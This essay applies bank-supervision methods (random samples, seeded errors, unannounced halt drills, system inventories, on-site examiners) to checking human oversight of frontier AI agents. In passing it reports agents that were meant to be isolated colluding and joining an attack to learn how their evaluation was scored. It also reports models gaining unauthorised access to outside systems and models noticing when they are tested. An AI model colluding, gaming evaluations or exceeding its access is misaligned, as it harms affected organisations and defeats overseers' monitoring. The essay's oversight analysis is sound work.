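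OpenAI has invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring systems, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The arrangements include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, a process for resolving disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

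Talking to employees on site could provide evidence that examining a model would not. For example, assessors could ask the people who handle alerts what they did with the last ten alerts. But unlike a bank, OpenAI has no legal duty to let assessors in, and an assessor who wants to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

OpenAI also voluntarily reports some misbehaviour by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports covering the previous six months. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication. When staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, so the group that advises on safeguards also decides whether to publish some of their failures.

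OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), it also calls on governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. Such laws could require developers to give access that they now grant voluntarily.

### What METR could conclude

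METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had already investigated the July incident. According to The Next Web, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike to help review the break-in.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. METR could hardly have counted the agents without detailed records of their actions, so OpenAI must have given it, or let it examine, much more than a written summary.

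An outsider with such records can establish fairly firmly what the agents did. The agents' motives are less certain, because the evidence for them comes largely from the reasoning the models wrote down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

METR studied the agents, so its findings are only indirect evidence about the people who were supposed to oversee them. The large number of agents that took part suggests that nobody was following their activity closely enough to intervene early. But the number doesn't show whether staff received alerts, understood them or had the authority to stop the evaluation.

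According to OpenAI's own account of 26 August, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, an internal service that the agents were using became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and the company began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day. The failure of the service, rather than any review of the agents' work, may have alerted the staff. To find out, an investigator would need the staff's messages and the alert log from the days before 4 July, and permission to interview whoever was on duty.

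## Which checks carry over to frontier AI

A bank examiner would ask for the staff's messages and the alert log on the first day of an investigation. A frontier AI developer can supply both, and it usually also has command-by-command transcripts of what its agents did, so missing records are less of an obstacle than they were at the lender Earnest.

Other obstacles are more serious. Agents do far more than people can read, so AI does part of the reviewing. Many of their tasks have no agreed right answer. For example, two good engineers may disagree about whether an agent should have repaired a program or rewritten it. Developers change their models and the connected tools so often that a finding may be out of date within weeks. Few people both understand these systems and know how to examine a company. Models may also detect signs that they are being tested, which the UK AI Security Institute's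 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives as one of several reasons why monitoring is getting harder.

### A named person and a list of systems

British banks have to name a senior manager who is accountable for their models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would similarly require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and a developer can name one in a day.

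The post of oversight officer can still be vacant. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed in March 2023 (Tarullo, 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). A supervisor should therefore ask what the named officer has stopped or delayed. AI agents also run at night and on weekends, so the supervisor needs to know who has the authority to halt them then.

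Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that safety officers who sign off a developer's evaluations should hold a licence from an industry body. An officer who signed something false could lose the licence, and one fired for refusing to sign could keep it and use it at another employer.

An inventory of a developer's AI systems is harder to produce. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list some of the systems a developer may be running besides its best-known product: unfinished versions of models, research models for internal use, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. They warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines the best-behaved system and treats it as typical. For example, an auditor could confirm that users approve a public coding agent's commands and never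 learn of an internal agent that has no approval step.

Besides the model's name, an entry should list what the model can access and who responds to its alerts, because the same model may be harmless in a chat window but risky once it can run commands. Developers change these settings often, so a list updated by hand every quarter will usually be out of date.

Even an up-to-date list may record only what the company intended. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained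 a fourth incident. The company noticed the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR.

All four tests were supposed to run offline, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An inventory based on the test plans would have wrongly listed them as offline. To check the inventory, an investigator has to start from evidence that doesn't depend on the plans, such as the network's record of outgoing connections, and trace each connection back to an agent. An investigator can also compare all the computing power a developer used with the jobs in its inventory. Brundage and colleagues consider this comparison technically difficult and expect auditors to take claims about computing power on trust in less demanding audits.

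### Independent challenge

An examiner can test a developer's internal safety group much as the FDIC's examiners test a bank's validators, but yearly reviews, as at US banks until 2026, are too slow for a developer that may replace a model several times a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews only for things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the fastest changes.

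Re-performance works for a developer's safety tests, because an outside team that reruns them on the same model should get similar results. It works less well for the decision to release a model, which depends on how much risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but do not replace them. That is true of daily work, since a team that visits twice a year can't answer alerts at night. But internal staff can't vouch for their own independence, so a developer also needs outside assessors.

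### Approvals that people had time to give

Capacity arithmetic carries over to frontier AI almost unchanged. ARI's definition of meaningful oversight includes whether a supervisor can still assess each distinct action, given the volume and speed of AI outputs.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, a person would need about 767,000 hours, or more than 400 working years, to review them. Anthropic doesn't claim that people read them all, but if another developer made such a claim, an investigator could reject it without reading any transcripts.

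The strictest standard in data protection law requires a person to review every decision. That standard still makes sense when an AI system decides about an individual, for example by rejecting a job applicant, but thousands of agents run too many commands for people to review each one. A developer can only claim that AI reviews the commands and that people check the quality of those reviews. An investigator therefore has to test that claim.

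Sampling approvals at random is as practical here as at the lender, and 299 approvals without a failure are still enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But "approved" in a log may mean that an engineer read the change, that a user had switched on a standing permission, or that another AI model approved it. The investigator has to separate these before drawing the sample, or most of the 299 may be changes that no human read.

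The investigator should also define a failure narrowly, for example as approving a file without opening it, because whether the code was good often has no clear answer. The sample covers only reviews of the model in use at the time. If the developer brings in a new model that writes longer and more convincing explanations, engineers may trust it more, so the investigator needs a new sample.

### Transcripts that no one flagged

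Developers can also use below-the-line samples, in which people read some of what the monitoring software passed over.

Suppose a developer's monitoring software leaves a million agent transcripts unflagged in a month. An investigator picks 300 of them at random, and people read them. They find three that contain a serious event, such as an agent using a password nobody had given it.

Finding a serious event in three of 300 transcripts suggests a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At that rate, about 10,000 in a million transcripts would contain a serious event, but the true number could plausibly be from 2,000 to 29,000.

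This range is wide, but the investigator can still use it. Suppose the software flagged 500 serious events in the same month and staff dealt with all of them. The developer could truthfully say that people follow up on every serious alert. But even if the software missed only 2,000 events, people saw a fifth of all serious events, and if it missed 10,000, they saw about 5%.

Reading the 300 transcripts takes 150 hours at half an hour each. Reading 3,000 would take 1,500 hours. If the rate stayed at 1%, this would narrow the interval to about 0.7% to 1.4%, but it probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

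Sampling fails for events that are very rare and very harmful. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten of the million transcripts contain such an event, people would have to read about 300,000 of them and find nothing. Only software can search on that scale, so people have to check the search by reading samples of the transcripts it cleared.

Anthropic's search leaves two groups to sample: the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over, and those that Claude reviewed and judged harmless. The second group is interesting because a Claude model was judging other Claude models' work and might share some of their blind spots. Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the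 time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

### Planting errors where the AI reviewer is weak

A developer can plant errors among the alerts its staff answer, as Anthropic did among its testers' approval requests. Each planted event needs a right answer that everyone accepts. An agent switching off its own logging would be a suitable test case, because no engineer would defend it. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about an agent that makes a research result look slightly better than it is, so that would be a poor test case, although such behaviour may be more common.

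An AI reviewer is in some ways easier to test than a person. It doesn't get tired or warn its colleagues about the test, and an investigator can give it 10,000 planted errors in an afternoon, so small samples are no longer a problem. But the result applies only to that version of the reviewer with those instructions, so the developer has to repeat the test after changing either.

Investigators should also test the people and the AI reviewer together. It is better to find out first which errors the AI reviewer misses and then plant those, because the people are there to catch them. If the AI reviewer catches the planted errors itself, the combined result will look excellent even if the people contribute nothing. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught hardly any of the dangerous commands that the automatic check missed.

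### Timing a stop from the beginning

OpenAI's 35-second stop is only the last of three stages:

time to halt = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

Suppose an agent at another invented developer starts copying files it shouldn't touch, taking one action every ten seconds. Staff notice after three weeks, take two hours to decide, and then stop it in 35 seconds.

| Stage | Time | Actions the agent takes meanwhile |
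|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | 21 days | About 181,000 |
| **Decide** | 2 hours | 720 |
| **Stop** | 35 seconds | 3 or 4 |

If staff noticed the problem after one day instead of 21, they would prevent about 173,000 actions, compared with at most four if the developer's engineers made the stop instantaneous.

Three weeks isn't an extreme assumption, since Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026 and the company didn't find it until August. A developer can take months to discover a test run that ended long ago, when there is nothing left to stop. But if a company doesn't notice an event for months, its oversight can't have stopped that event.

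A halt drill should start with a violation rather than an order to stop. The investigator has an agent do something clearly forbidden inside a closed test system, without telling anyone on duty, and records the time. The investigator can then see from the log when the software raised an alert, when a person opened it, when someone decided what to do and when the agent stopped. A separate drill can test only the stop on real jobs, preferably ones that are easy to restart, because halting an agent halfway through a change to a live database could do damage.

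Developers have the equipment for such drills, but no supervisor currently makes regular unannounced visits to run them. The drills should take place at night and on holidays too, since Citigroup's traders and monitoring staff had their worst day on a holiday. Even after ten successful drills, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, so the investigator should examine the slowest drill closely and ask what delayed people.

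### Making false numbers costly

As in California, penalties for false statements give companies a reason to keep their claims vague. To counter this, ARI proposes that developers report specific numbers every quarter, including how much of their computing power goes to autonomous AI research and what share of the output a person examined. After a material change, they would have four business days to file an update. They would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the records that support their reports. Developers that corrected their own mistakes in good faith would be protected, and none would be penalized for reporting an accurate number that looks bad.

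Without that last protection, a developer that expected a fine for honestly reporting a 2% review rate might stop measuring, as U.S. Bank did.

Someone also has to check the numbers that companies report. In a fictional account of how its proposal might work, ARI describes examiners who work inside a developer and file their own estimates each quarter, which the regulator compares with the company's. If a company reported that people had reviewed 30% of its agents' changes, but examiners found signs of review in only 12 of 100 randomly chosen changes, the company would have to explain the difference.

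A review rate is easy to inflate, so the regulator would also need the review times and, ideally, the results of planted errors.

### Audits with assurance levels

Private auditors could carry out many of these checks before any new regulator exists. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. AVERI launched in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The accompanying proposal by Brundage and colleagues defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit.

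| Level | Length and access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, company statements, some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **AAL-2** | Months; samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
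| **AAL-3** | Several years; any system or process, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 is too weak for checking claims of human oversight, because its auditors largely accept what the company tells them and can't detect when its practice differs from its documents, which is what a supervisor needs to find out. AAL-2 auditors would read logs of how staff escalated problems and ask people in different departments how they really make decisions.

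In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Much of the difficulty at the top two levels concerns computing hardware and hidden training runs. Running a halt drill or sampling 300 transcripts doesn't depend on solving those problems, so a developer could allow both in an AAL-2 audit.

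A shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem. In a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that most of what such a system would need does not yet exist, including measurement methods and institutions to carry out the assessments.

ARI also sees no healthy market for private auditors yet and wants government examiners to do all the work at first. Private firms could join later, but only the government would decide whether a developer's framework is good enough. That decision matters because a company could follow its framework fully and still provide little human oversight, if the framework only requires staff to review one alert in a thousand.

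The proposals also differ on what a developer gets in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. ARI would give no legal immunity for passing an examination. Ball's offer could persuade developers to admit auditors voluntarily, but a more valuable certificate also gives developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

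### Should examiners move in?

Some researchers want to go further and have developers supervised like the largest US banks, by teams that each follow one company all year. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton business school, argued for this in the Wall Street Journal in May. A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post that attacks their idea, quotes their main argument that the leading AI companies, like banks, are too complex for written rules alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable for a single approval.

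Wills adds in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors can start by gathering information, building expertise and giving informal advice, and tighten their demands only if they find a serious risk. This approach suits a technology for which nobody can yet write good detailed rules.

The best argument for keeping examiners on site to check human oversight is that they can notice changes. In ARI's fictional account, the examiner in charge knows that an internal evaluation used to take six weeks and asks why it now takes two. A visitor who saw only the two-week evaluation would have no reason to ask. Examiners who are already in the building can also run a halt drill on an ordinary day without anyone noticing their arrival.

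Cost is the most obvious objection and probably the easiest to answer. A single bank examination can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), and a standing team costs more. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people at each of the eight largest bank holding companies. But by the essay's count, only three to six US companies are at the frontier of AI. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a team of 12 would cost $12 million a year per developer. ARI's proposal covers only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training models, and the largest could easily pay such a fee.

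The government would find it harder to pay those salaries. Thomas argues that Congress won't let civil servants earn $1 million and instead proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. But not every examiner has to be an AI engineer. A former bank examiner could do ordinary audit work well, such as comparing alert times with staff rotas.

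A Plebe's Site objects that AI software is too critical to national security to share with officials, because the US government is bad at keeping spies out and its employees leak secrets. Wills, who favours supervision, also accepts that supervisors would become a target for hackers.

Technology can reduce this risk for the models themselves. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment that hid the model's weights from AVERI and the test questions from Google. That pilot tested the model's answers, not the work of Google's staff. Checks on human oversight mostly need alert logs, rotas and interviews. The records can contain trade secrets, but a thief couldn't use them to run the model, and examiners could read them at the company's offices.

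The public may also never learn what supervisors find. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, notes that outsiders usually see the details of bank supervision only after a bank has failed. If AI supervision worked the same way, a developer could keep advertising its human oversight after examiners had found it inadequate. Publishing a few standard results for each developer, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, would solve much of this problem without revealing how the models work.

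Capture is harder to prevent. Examiners who spend years at one company may come to see things its way, or hope to work there for several times their salary. Wills has proposed moving examiners to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same question at several companies at once. ARI also wants rotation and limits on job changes. Rotation means that the examiner who remembers the six-week evaluation eventually leaves. Comparing companies has fewer drawbacks. If examiners plant the same 50 errors at four developers, an examiner who favors one of them can't easily make its poor result look good.

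The objection with the most evidence is that supervisors' checks can become box-ticking. Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, about twice the average for US banks, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Tarullo finds that its supervisors looked almost exclusively at the bank's process for managing its cash and paid little attention to how much cash it could raise. When the bank's own models gave worrying results, it changed their assumptions, and the supervisors were slow to react. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

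A developer could raise its alert threshold whenever its staff had too many alerts, much as U.S. Bank capped its alerts. An examiner who checked only whether the developer had a procedure for setting the threshold might be satisfied.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* recommends that AI supervisors start with the developer's risk management process and investigate further when necessary, as the Federal Reserve does. Tarullo's account suggests they should use the reverse order. If they first read 300 unflagged transcripts, they would know whether the process was working before anyone explained it to them.

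Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that good evidence isn't enough if nobody acts on it, both for banks before 2008 and for AI companies now. Tarullo found a similar delay in acting on evidence at Silicon Valley Bank. He expects supervision to fail sometimes even under leaders who believe in it, partly because agencies control their examiners with detailed procedures that discourage them from using their judgement. His best hope for improvement is that supervisors will use AI themselves. They would then have to show that a person checks what their own AI misses.

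An outsider without continuing access needs the developer's agreement each time to draw the sample, plant the errors or start the timing. The objections are good reasons to limit how long examiners stay at one company and to publish some of their results, but none of them includes another way to get this evidence.

The table sorts the checks by how well they transfer to frontier AI. The last three rows list standards from other fields that a frontier developer can't meet or that would mislead a supervisor.

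| Check | Does it carry over? | Why, or what has to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Named responsible person** | Yes | The company only has to choose someone and give them real authority |
| **Capacity arithmetic** | Yes | It needs only case numbers, reading times and staff numbers |
| **Inventory of systems and agents** | With changes | List tools and permissions too; compare the list with network records |
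| **Independent challenge** | With changes | Reviews follow releases and incidents |
| **Random samples of approvals** | With changes | Separate human approvals from automatic ones; draw a new sample for each model |
| **Below-the-line samples** | With changes | People read samples of what the AI reviewers cleared |
| **Seeded errors** | With changes | Plant clear-cut errors that the AI reviewer misses; repeat after every update |
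| **Unannounced halt drills** | With changes | Start the clock at the event, not at the order to stop |
| **Examiners with continuing access** | With changes | New legal powers; start from samples, then look at procedures |
| **Penalties for false statements** | With changes | The law prescribes which numbers developers must report |
| **A person reviews every action** | No | Agents take far too many actions |
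| **A yearly review of each model** | No | The developer may have replaced the model by then |
| **A clean sample as proof that disasters don't happen** | No | The worst events are too rare to show up in a sample that people can read |
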